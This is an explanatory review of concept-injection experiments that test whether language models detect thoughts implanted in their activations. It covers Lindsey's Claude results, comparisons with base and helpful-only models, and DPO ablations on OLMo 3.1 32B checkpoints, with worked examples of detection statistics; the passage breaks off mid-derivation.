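# How post-training and model size affect the detection of injected concepts in open-weight language models

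## How an injected concept tests a model's self-report

Concept injection tests whether a language model's statements about its internal state depend on that state. While the model answers a question, an experimenter adds a pattern to its internal computations, such as the one associated with the word "bread", and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. The experimenter knows the right answer because they added the pattern.

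Ordinary conversation can't show whether a model's self-reports are accurate, because models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about the writers' own thoughts and feelings. A model can therefore write fluently about an inner life without describing anything that happens inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected concepts into Anthropic's Claude models and reported that the largest sometimes detected them, that models without assistant training did not, and that the kind of assistant training made a difference. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that they could not repeat the experiment directly because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access. Other researchers have turned to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run and examine. Some developers also publish checkpoints,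 copies of the model saved at earlier points in its training, which researchers can use to test when detection begins.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token, one at a time. For each token it keeps a list of numbers. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the list has 5,376 entries. The model passes the list through 62 layers in sequence. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

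To inject a concept, an experimenter adds numbers to the stream just as a layer does, and the later layers process the total. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in this 5,376-dimensional space, so it is fairly clear which numbers to add. Pushing the activations along such a direction makes a model talk about the concept. An earlier Anthropic demonstration did this with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge constantly.

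### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet trained to answer as an assistant. All later training is called post-training, and it produces the instruct model, which is the released assistant.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the sequence unusually fully for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their base models saw up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then a shorter stage of long documents. Three stages of post-training follow:

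- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model learns to imitate example answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe, gives the size of this stage as 2.1 million examples.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** The model sees two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The same recipe uses 150 thousand pairs.
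- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones, often where a program can check them, as with a sum or a piece of code.

The difference between the first two stages is easiest to see in the quantity that DPO makes as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋) ] )

Here p₊ is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, and q₊ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the stage gives to it; p₋ and q₋ are the same for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the comparison with the frozen copy counts. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. SFT can show the model what to write, but it has no rejected answer to show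 what the model should write less often.

Differences between checkpoints are hard to attribute to a single training stage. The second part of Olmo 3's base training uses selected material that deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the base model has already seen assistant-like text. The order of the stages also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5 8B, another model with published checkpoints, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO. Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes this point about value preferences and addresses the problem by training models along five different paths.

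### One trial with "bread"

"Bread" is one of Lindsey's 50 test words. The first step is to find its concept vector, the direction that stands for it. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, on the last token before the answer begins. The experimenter then does the same for 100 other words, averages the results and subtracts the average:

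v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes what all these prompts share, such as being a request and coming from a user. What remains should be mostly about bread, though Lindsey concedes that a vector may carry meanings for the model other than the intended one.

The experimenter then chooses a layer and an injection strength, α, and during the test replaces the activations h at that layer with h + α·v. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose layer 37 of 62 and α = 4 for Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 and 4 worked best, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the strongest model. The model reports nothing if the injection is too weak, and the concept dominates its answer if the injection is too strong. For example, one answer when "vegetables" was injected too strongly was "fruits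 and vegetables are good for me".

Both groups chose the settings that gave the best results, so their headline rates describe a model under favourable conditions. Injection strengths also do not carry over from one study to another. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used the same layer of Gemma 3 27B, layer 37, but a strength of 0.2, a twentieth of what Macar and colleagues used, which suggests that the two studies scale their vectors differently. When Macar and colleagues compare checkpoints, they extract each vector from the same checkpoint they inject it into, because a direction that represents bread in the instruct model may represent something slightly different in the base model.

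The experimenter then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is scripted as "Ok.", and the experimenter asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..." In Lindsey's set-up, the injection begins just before the words "Trial 1", which introduce the question, and continues until the answer ends, so the model processes the explanation without interference. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

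Finally, a second language model, the judge, grades the answer. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4, and Macar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini. If the injected concept is bread, "Yes, I notice an injected thought about bread" counts as both noticing and naming, while the same sentence about apples counts only as noticing. "Bread. The thought is about bread" gets no credit for naming, because the word came before the claim and the model could have picked it up from its own output. Some answers show the concept's influence even though the model doesn't recognize it. With "oceans" injected, a Claude model denied detecting anything and then remarked that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

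The detection rate also depends on how garbled answers are counted. Macar and colleagues count them as failures to detect, while Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, exclude them from the total. If 100 injections produce 40 garbled answers and 30 coherent claims of detection, the detection rate is 30 per cent under the first rule and 50 per cent under the second.

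### Why noticing is harder than naming

Naming an injected concept is probably easier than detecting that one was injected. The injected vector already points towards "bread", and in a late layer that is close to an instruction to print the word. A model that has begun a sentence with "The thought is about" can finish it correctly without monitoring its own internal state, because "bread" now has the highest score. Lindsey makes the same point with a model that someone stimulates to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins a normal answer and then says "love".

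The first half of the question has no such shortcut, because the concept of bread is unrelated to the answer "Yes". To answer "Yes" under injection and "No" otherwise, the model has to compute something more, such as whether its current activations fit the conversation so far. Macar and colleagues therefore concentrate on detection.

In practice, a model can report an injection without correctly naming the concept. According to *Did I See It or Think It?*, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that also takes images, reported 61 per cent of concept injections and gave no false reports when nothing had been injected, but it named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models also reported injections and then guessed the wrong concept, most often "apple". A "Yes" could still have a more mundane explanation, such as the injection merely disrupting the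 model's tendency to answer "No".

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions.

1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may only be repeating its training data.
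3. **Internality.** The causal path runs inside the model and does not pass through its own earlier output. The bridge-obsessed Claude fails here, since it showed no sign of recognising its obsession until it had mentioned the bridge over and over.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model has internally registered a fact about its state ("there is a thought about love here") before or while it reports it, and does more than turn the state straight into words.

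Injection suits the second condition because the experimenter controls the cause. The rule that the claim must not come after the word addresses the third. Lindsey says his experiments do not directly demonstrate the fourth. They offer indirect evidence for it, because answering a yes-or-no question requires an extra step.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the extra step shows much. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would also pass, and nobody would say it represents its own states. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported injections in these trials too. When the models were given a third option, that the text had been tampered with, Llama performed near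 chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

A "Yes" from these models may therefore mean little more than that something is unusual. This is consistent with Lindsey's own suggestion that an anomaly detector is a possible mechanism. The two papers differ on whether such a signal already counts as a representation of the model's own state. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that failing the three-way test does not prove that no such representation exists, because a real monitor could register what is in its states without registering how it got there.

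### Rates and net scores

The studies report their results in a handful of quantities, not always under the same names.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injection trials in which the model says it notices an injected thought, whether or not it names it correctly |
| False positive rate | Share of control trials in which it says so |
| Rate of detection with identification | Share of injection trials in which it says so and names the concept correctly |
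| Forced identification rate | Share of injection trials in which it names the concept correctly after the experimenter has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" as the start of its answer |
| Net detection | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
| Net identification | Rate of detection with identification minus false positive rate |

A detection rate means nothing without the false positive rate beside it. Take two models with invented results, each on 100 injection trials and 100 control trials:

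| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Says it notices, injection trials | 36 | 36 |
| Says it notices, control trials | 2 | 35 |
| Notices and names correctly | 20 | 4 |
| Net detection | +34 points | +1 point |
| Net identification | +18 points | −31 points |

Both models have a detection rate of 36 per cent, but only model A distinguishes trials with an injected concept from trials without one. Model B answers "Yes" about a third of the time in both cases. Its rate is one point higher when a concept is injected, but this difference is noise, since its standard error is nearly 7 points with this many trials.

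Net identification is the stricter score, because it subtracts every false claim but counts only claims that name the right concept. Model B scores −31 because it readily says "Yes" and often gets the name wrong, so the score does not show that injection confuses it. A model that noticed every injection, never raised a false alarm and always guessed "apple" would score +100 for net detection but 0 for net identification, unless "apple" was one of the injected concepts. Lindsey ranks the Claude models by net identification, while Macar and colleagues rank their training experiments by net detection, so figures from the two papers cannot be compared without conversion.

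### Consciousness and natural states

None of these numbers measures consciousness. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) says that its results do not show whether Claude might be conscious. At most, it adds, they could be a hint of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, and even that is unclear. The results are not evidence about subjective experience, and Macar and colleagues likewise warn against taking their own findings as evidence of it.

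The experimenter also can't check much of what a model says in a successful trial. Gemma 3 27B, with "garlic" injected, reported the thought correctly and added, "I can practically smell it!" The experimenter can check whether a concept was injected and whether the model named the right one, but has nothing to compare the reported smell with.

The test also doesn't establish whether models can accurately report states that arise without an experimenter. Training doesn't include injected vectors, and Lindsey says it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions. A model could reliably report an injected "bread" concept and still misdescribe how it reached an answer. Earlier work that Lindsey cites found that models gave incorrect descriptions of how they do arithmetic.

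## The Claude comparison that raised the question

Lindsey's evidence about training comes from comparing Claude models on the injection test. He tested nine released models, unreleased variants with different post-training, and some base models. The two best models noticed and named the injected concept in about a fifth of trials. No base model had a net score above zero.

### The models and the search for the best setting

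The nine released models, which Lindsey calls production models, were, from newest to oldest, Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. Within a generation, Opus is the most capable line and Haiku the least. The list also runs roughly from most to least capable, although Opus 3 beats the 3.5 models in some areas. Lindsey finished his experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

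The unreleased variants are "helpful-only" models. Each starts from the same base model as its production counterpart, but Anthropic post-trained it to avoid refusing requests, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Any real difference between the two models' scores therefore has to come from post-training, so this is probably the best-controlled comparison in the paper.

For each model, Lindsey tried layers at roughly even intervals from the first to the last, with four injection strengths at each layer. He ran 50 trials at each combination of layer and strength, each with a concept drawn at random from his list of 50. He compared the models using the combination at which each performed best.

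That procedure slightly inflates every model's score, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose a model's true success rate were 10 per cent at all of 40 combinations. With 50 trials each, the best of the 40 would still reach 20 per cent or more about six times in ten. This effect probably doesn't explain Opus 4.1's score, since the model scored 18 per cent in another 50 trials with a slightly different prompt. The order of the weaker models is less certain, because with 50 trials the difference between 4 and 10 per cent is three answers.

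The grading also affects comparisons between models with different post-training, because the judge had to fail any answer in which the model denied having thoughts or being able to introspect. A model that Anthropic had trained to make such denials would score badly even if its activations contained usable information about the injection.

### What the production models scored

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both noticed and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of injection trials. Some other models also did so, at lower rates. Production models made no false claims in 100 control trials, which is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3 per cent.

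The 20 per cent is an average over quite different concepts. In a separate comparison of word categories, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success in every category. It noticed no random vectors until Lindsey made them as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed only 9 in 100. Concept vectors worked at a quarter of that strength, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. At strength 4, Opus 4.1 noticed vectors pointing in the opposite direction to a concept about as often as concept vectors, but the words it named followed no clear pattern.

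The score also depends on telling the model about injection beforehand. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "Yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspective awareness. When he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions, Lindsey found no general tendency to say "Yes" under injection, which would have been a simpler explanation of the main result.

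Below the two Opus models, scores did not closely follow capability, and Anthropic notes in its summary that smaller models did not consistently do worse. The evidence that capability affects scores is therefore rather weak. It rests on the two Opus models at the top of the ranking, which are closely related and were also the newest. They differed from the older models in both capability and training, and Anthropic doesn't publish the details needed to separate the two effects.

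Other experiments in the paper give some support to the idea that Opus 4 and 4.1 are special, although the gap is often one of degree:

- Lindsey showed each model a sentence while injecting an unrelated word, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say which word it was thinking about. All the models did well above chance, and the two Opus models did best.
- He forced a model to answer with an out-of-place word and then asked whether it had meant to. Models usually apologised. If he had injected the word's concept beforehand, they apologised less, and the effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Many other models showed it too.
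- He asked models to think about a word while copying an unrelated sentence. Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. This happened in every model he tested, regardless of capability.

If a capability threshold separates models that can introspect from models that can't, it must apply specifically to detecting injected thoughts. These results don't point to a threshold for every task that involves a model's internal states.

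### What helpful-only and base models add

Results varied among the helpful-only variants. Some claimed to detect injected thoughts at a high rate when there were none. In such cases, the helpful-only Opus 4 most often named "apple" or "elephant", but it also named umbrellas, carousels and the colour blue. By contrast, the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 made significantly more correct claims with injection than false claims without it.

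Lindsey attributes this to some older production models being reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. On this account, training against refusals removes the reluctance and reveals an ability the models already had. Anthropic's summary goes a little further and says that helpful-only variants of several models often did better than the production versions. That is fair for some of the older models, but a variant that makes many false claims has become more willing to say "Yes" and may not be any better at telling when a concept has been injected.

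A simple calculation shows how much willingness alone can do. Suppose an injection raises some internal signal by one standard deviation on average, and the model says "Yes" whenever the signal passes a threshold. The signal varies from trial to trial in the usual bell-shaped way. The table gives the results for a cautious and a willing version of this imaginary model:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the control average | "Yes" in control trials | "Yes" in injection trials | Net detection |
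|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 7% | +6 points |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | +34 points |

Net detection rises more than fivefold although the signal is the same. A difference between a production model and its helpful-only variant could arise this way, with post-training changing only how readily the model reports the signal, or it could come from a change in the signal itself. Lindsey writes of post-training "eliciting" introspective abilities, which fits the first explanation.

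The base models, by contrast, had fairly high false positive rates, and none achieved a net score above zero. Lindsey concludes from this that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness. In the imaginary model above, net detection stays positive wherever the threshold lies, so a change in willingness alone could not bring it down to zero.

But Lindsey's net score is net identification, which can be negative when net detection is positive. For example, a hypothetical base model might claim an injection in 50 per cent of injection trials and 35 per cent of control trials, and name the concept correctly in 10 per cent of injection trials. Its net detection would be +15 points and its net identification −25. A score at or below zero therefore shows that the base models failed Lindsey's test, but not whether injection made them more likely to claim an injection.

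A base model might also give false positives simply because it treats the experiment as a transcript to continue. The researcher in that transcript has just said that half of the trials contain an injected thought, so "Yes" about half the time would be a sensible prediction. To find out whether anything in the model's activations influences that prediction, an experimenter needs to measure the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, in both the base model and the assistant trained from it.

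### What Lindsey concedes

Lindsey claims that models differ because overall improvements in intelligence help introspection and because post-training strongly affects performance, but he qualifies both claims. In a footnote to the base-model result, he says it is unclear whether the gaps among post-trained models come from pretraining, post-training or both. He also lists as a limitation that the set of models is not well controlled, since Claude models differ from one another in many ways.

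The footnote greatly limits what the base-model result can show. Even if detection requires post-training, Opus 4.1 could owe its lead over Haiku 3 entirely to better pretraining, with similar post-training bringing out more in a stronger model. Or its post-training could be better suited to the task. Both explanations predict that base models fail, so the comparison with base models can't distinguish them.

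Sonnet 4 belongs to the same generation as Opus 4 but is less capable. It didn't stand out in the main test, as one would expect if capability mattered most. However, when the models were asked the simpler question of what they were thinking about, Sonnet 4 and the two Opus models named the injected concept significantly more often than the rest. That question tests only naming, and we can't conclude much from the comparison without knowing how similar the two Claude 4 models' post-training was.

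### A later test on Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic researchers returned to injected thoughts in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied which internal representations a model can put into words, mostly using Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they computed a direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. They then used these directions in a version of Lindsey's test.

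The important difference from his protocol was that the researchers wrote the model's claim of detection themselves, after telling it that a thought might have been implanted. They therefore measured forced identification. With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", one of the two favourites of the helpful-only Opus 4. When the researchers injected a word's direction throughout the user's message, the model named that word in most trials. Injecting "lightning" produced the word where the answer called for a concept, but not earlier in the reply.

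They also made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one in two. The first part, a combination of 16 word directions, typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. When both parts were scaled to the same size, the first led the model to name the concept nearly as often as a pure word direction did. The rest of the vector rarely did so, even at several times the strength. So most of a concept vector seems to contribute little to naming, at least in Sonnet 4.5.

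None of this changes the 20 per cent figure for Opus 4.1, and "a majority of trials" is not evidence that newer Claude models have become better at noticing injected concepts.

The same paper also compares a post-trained Claude model with its base model, and this comparison is more relevant to the effects of training. After post-training, the model's internal word representations included the assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, while it was still reading the user's message. When the researchers forced it to begin an answer against its preferences, a representation of "but" appeared. This suggests that post-training adds some monitoring of the assistant's behaviour, which could plausibly help a model detect injected concepts. The evidence is indirect because the comparison did not test whether either model noticed an injection.

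### Three explanations and what they predict

At least three explanations fit Lindsey's results. One is that any large language model can detect injected concepts once its developer has trained it to be an assistant, and Claude was just the first one tested. Another is that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's training. A third is that only the most capable Claude models have it, because the internal mechanisms it requires develop late, as models become more capable.

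Lindsey doesn't present these explanations as rivals. He comes closest to the general one in his abstract, where he draws a broad conclusion about "current language models" from tests on one company's models. He also suggests that introspective abilities may emerge alongside other improvements, which is a weaker claim than saying that only the best Claude models have passed a threshold. He does not propose that Anthropic's methods are unique.

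Anthropic's summary is more explicit, giving two possible reasons for the success of Opus 4 and 4.1: sophisticated mechanisms that emerge only at higher capability, or post-training that better encourages introspection. It adds that tests on open-source models and other companies' models could show whether the pattern is specific to how Anthropic trains Claude.

| Explanation | What it predicts for open models | What would count against it |
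|---|---|---|
| Any large post-trained model can do it | Instruct models from several developers detect injections and their base models don't | Large instruct models with no net detection |
| Anthropic's training produces it | Other developers' models fail, whatever their size | Clear detection in a model trained without Anthropic's methods |
| Only the most capable Claude models have it | No open model succeeds; if the real cause is capability, only the strongest do | Clear detection in a small or much weaker model |

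Macar and colleagues studied detection in open models, and *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports an extensive replication of Lindsey's test in large open models. If these positive results hold up, models other than Claude can pass the test.

Weaker versions of both explanations remain possible. Anthropic may use a method that other developers also use, such as training on preferred and rejected answers, and that method may be what enables all of their models to detect injected concepts. Greater capability may raise the detection rate gradually, without any threshold. Both could be true if, for example, pretraining supplies a signal that is stronger in better models and post-training teaches the models to report it.

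These possibilities require different comparisons. To find which part of post-training matters, researchers need to compare the same model before and after each stage. The best way to test the effect of size is to compare models within one family, where the developer has kept the training recipe roughly the same. A model's failure to detect an injection is harder to interpret than a success, because the model might succeed at another layer or strength, or it might detect the injection internally and still answer "No" by default.

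## OLMo 3.1 32B at four stages of training

Macar and colleagues ran the injection test on four successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. The version saved after DPO was the first that could distinguish injection trials from control trials. They then repeated a small part of the DPO stage, changing one component at a time to see which mattered. These experiments link detection to a particular kind of post-training much more directly than the Claude comparison could. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from greater sensitivity to injections and how much from fewer false alarms.

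### Why OLMo suits the question

Few developers publish enough checkpoints for this comparison. Google offers base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 but no intermediate ones, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo after every stage of training, along with the data and code. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses the same checkpoints for an unrelated purpose, lists them as the OLMo 3 base model followed by SFT, DPO and final instruct versions labeled 3.1.

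The public training data matter as much as the checkpoints. Leon Bergen, a researcher at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, told the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that his team did not have to guess which part of OLMo's training caused an effect, because they could change one component and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Macar and colleagues use the same method in their retraining experiments.

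The step from the base model to the SFT checkpoint includes two rounds of SFT. The first taught a sister model to write out long chains of reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues started the assistant's SFT from that model instead of the base model because this raised the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter version by 3.3 points. A difference between the base and SFT checkpoints could therefore come from either round. The step from SFT to DPO is a single stage of training, and most of the argument depends on that step.

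### The four checkpoints

The test used Lindsey's 50 words. Macar and colleagues injected each concept at layer 25 of 64, with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They also tried layers 19 and 22. The base model has no conversation format, so they gave it the exchange as plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant".

The base model and the SFT checkpoint both often claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none. The SFT checkpoint's claims were no more common on injection trials than on control trials. After DPO, the false positive rate fell to about zero, while the model still reported some of the real injections. At layer 25 and strength 4, net detection was −11.5 points for the SFT checkpoint and +9.8 for the DPO checkpoint. The change began before the reinforcement learning stage, which may have changed the rates further.

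Macar and colleagues call detection after DPO "moderate", which slightly overstates it. Net detection was 9.8 percentage points with almost no false positives, so the model detected roughly one injection in ten. It detected and correctly named the concept in 3.5 per cent of trials, compared with about 20 per cent for Opus 4 and 4.1 in Lindsey's experiments.

The choice of layer may have reduced OLMo's detection of injected concepts. Layer 25 is about 40 per cent of the way through the model, whereas the best layer was about 60 per cent of the way through Gemma 3 27B and two thirds of the way through Lindsey's strongest Claude model. A smaller problem is that checkpoints are compared at the same strength, although each supplies its own concept vectors. If one checkpoint's vectors are longer, strength 4 disturbs that checkpoint more.

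### What DPO changes in the model

The DPO loss is easier to follow with its main part written as a single quantity:

m = log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋)

loss = −log σ(β · m)

As before, p comes from the model in training and q from the frozen copy, so m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 when m reaches 10 and to 0.05 when m reaches 30.

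The strength of the push on m is β · σ(−β · m). It fades once m is several times larger than 1/β, so pairs the model already separates well have little further effect. A larger β makes the push fade at a smaller m and keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

OLMo's developers assembled almost 260,000 preference pairs for this stage. In about half of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 compared answers from a pool of open models, and the developers used the worst as the rejected answer. The prompts cover chat, maths, code, safety, science and other ordinary assistant work. None of the listed sources involves injected thoughts, so the change in detection is rather surprising.

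### Retraining with one ingredient changed

Macar and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, about 2 per cent of the total. They went through the pairs once, in 625 small updates. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

Some versions use a different loss or different data. Several versions include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-token predictions move away from those of the frozen copy. The table gives every result at layer 25 and strength 4.

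| Training | What it does | Net detection, points | Notices and names, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, standard | Uses the loss above with β = 0.1 | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 0.8 |
| Margin loss with KL | Compares the answers with a different formula | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 1.1 |
| DPO without a reference | Drops the frozen copy from the loss | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | Full DPO stage by OLMo's developers | +9.8 ± 0.5 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
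| DPO on the base model | Skips SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 | 2.4 ± 0.7 |
| DPO, shuffled | Swaps preferred and rejected at random in half the pairs | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6 ± 0.8 |
| Official SFT checkpoint | Starting point for most of the runs | −11.5 ± 2.4 | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
| SFT on preferred answers | Imitates them and ignores the rejected ones | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6 ± 0.9 |
| The same with KL | Adds a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8 ± 1.0 |
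| SFT on rejected answers | Imitates the worse answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6 ± 0.9 |
| DPO, reversed | Prefers the worse answer in every pair | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0 ± 0.4 |

The margins appear to be standard errors, since those for the official checkpoints match the standard errors expected from 100 trials on each of 50 words. If so, a 95 per cent interval would extend about twice as far on either side.

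All the successful runs compare a better answer with a worse one. The exact formula hardly matters. The margin loss takes the log probability per token of each answer, ℓ₊ and ℓ₋, and penalises the model until the first exceeds the second by 1:

loss = max(0, 1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)) + 0.5 · KL

This formula is quite different from DPO's, but the result is practically the same. DPO also works without the frozen copy, so staying close to the earlier model cannot be the cause. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, but adding one to SFT gave no improvement. Macar and colleagues conclude that the contrast between the answers is the main cause.

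DPO applied directly to the base model gave +8.4, so the model does not need a separate SFT stage first. That doesn't make it a test on a model that has never seen an assistant, because OLMo's base training already includes assistant-like text. (The same approach also produced some detection in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, though much less than in Google's instruct model.)

Training OLMo on 5,000 more SFT examples left its net detection unchanged, within the margin of error. The model had already been through a full SFT stage with many of the same kinds of prompts, so this result shows only that a little more imitation of ordinary answers doesn't produce detection. It remains unclear what SFT on examples of correct detection would do.

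DPO's advantage over imitation also appears outside introspection. Ettinger and colleagues found that OLMo's reasoning model got worse when they trained it to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers, but improved when they paired similar answers with worse ones and used DPO. They think the model had little left to learn from imitation but could still learn from the contrast between the answers. Detection may have improved for the same reason as maths and coding did.

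The small retraining run also beat the official DPO checkpoint by 4.6 points, using about a fiftieth as many preference pairs, so more preference training evidently doesn't guarantee better detection. A longer run may also make the model more reluctant to say "Yes", which would lower the detection rate once false positives are near zero.

### The subject of the prompts and the choice of β

Macar and colleagues tested whether detection came from a particular kind of preference data, such as examples of how to answer questions about oneself. They divided the preference pairs into eight domains and trained the SFT checkpoint on each domain alone, then on the other seven together. If detection depended on one domain, removing that domain should prevent it.

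| Domain | Net detection, this domain alone | Net detection, all other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | +14.9 ± 1.8 | +8.3 ± 2.3 |
| General | +11.9 ± 2.3 | +13.1 ± 2.2 |
| Instruction following | +10.5 ± 2.3 | +11.6 ± 2.2 |
| Science | +8.7 ± 2.3 | +11.9 ± 2.3 |
| Code | +8.3 ± 2.2 | +14.2 ± 2.3 |
| Maths | +7.8 ± 2.4 | +12.7 ± 2.2 |
| Standard language-processing tasks | +6.5 ± 2.5 | +11.1 ± 2.3 |
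| Safety | +3.8 ± 2.7 | +11.5 ± 2.3 |

No domain is necessary. The paper's main text says that each domain is sufficient, but a caption in its appendix says that none is. The figures support the main text for seven of the eight domains. The exception is safety, where +3.8 is less than two standard errors from zero.

The most informative result here is that DPO on coding pairs alone can improve detection. A comparison between a good and a bad Python program contains nothing about the model's inner states, so whatever DPO teaches must be quite general. The model trained on coding pairs detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.4 per cent of trials. The model trained on maths pairs did so in 1.6 per cent, slightly below the SFT checkpoint from which both runs started. Training on maths pairs therefore improved the model's detection but not its ability to name the concept.

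The value of β matters much more than the subject of the prompts. Net detection was +5.8 with β = 0.01, +14.4 with β = 0.1 and −0.3 with β = 0.5, so the headline figure of +14.4 comes from the best of three settings. With β = 0.5, the model does no better than chance even though the pairs are correctly labelled and the loss is ordinary DPO, possibly because the gradient shrinks too early and the model changes too little. Training on a contrast between answers is therefore not enough by itself to produce detection.

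### Half the gain came without a preference signal

The run with shuffled pairs is the nearest thing in the experiment to a placebo. It uses the same text, the same loss and the same number of updates, but the labels no longer show which answer is better. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss for a pair is

½ · [ −log σ(β · m) − log σ(−β · m) ]

which is smallest when m = 0. Shuffled training therefore pushes, on average, towards neither kind of answer and resists movement in either direction. One would expect the model to stay near the SFT checkpoint's −11.5.

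The DPO run with shuffled preference labels reached +0.6. That is about 12 of the 26 points between the SFT checkpoint and the standard DPO run, so nearly half of the apparent gain came without any information about which answers were better. Sampling error in the test is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference, which is more than three standard errors. The particular shuffle used could account for some of it. Runs that left out a single domain scored between +8.3 and +14.2, which suggests that modest changes in the data can move the score by several points, although 12 would be a lot.

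The preference labels still matter. Standard DPO beat the shuffled run by about 14 points, more than four standard errors, and the run with every pair reversed scored 22 points below it. Macar and colleagues are right that contrastive training in the correct direction has an effect that shuffled training doesn't. But 14 points is a better estimate of how much of the change comes from the preferences than the 26-point gap.

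Macar and colleagues also say they did not identify how post-training causes the change. Their abstract for the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more general than the fuller paper. In it, they credit post-training rather than pretraining and don't mention DPO.

### Fewer false alarms or more sensitivity?

A model that answers "No" to everything has a net detection of 0, which is 11.5 points above the SFT checkpoint. Any training that makes the model stop saying "Yes" can therefore produce a large improvement without giving it any ability to detect injections. The climb to 0 makes up more than half of the 21-point rise in the official checkpoints, and only the rest requires the model to respond to the injection.

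The negative scores themselves need an explanation. If the SFT checkpoint simply ignored injections, it should say "Yes" equally often in both kinds of trial and score 0. One possible cause is that Macar and colleagues count garbled answers as failures to detect, since injections produce such answers and control trials rarely do. Suppose that a model has no sensitivity, says "Yes" in a share f of coherent answers, and gives a garbled answer in a share g of injection trials. Its net detection is then

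(1 − g) · f − f = −g · f
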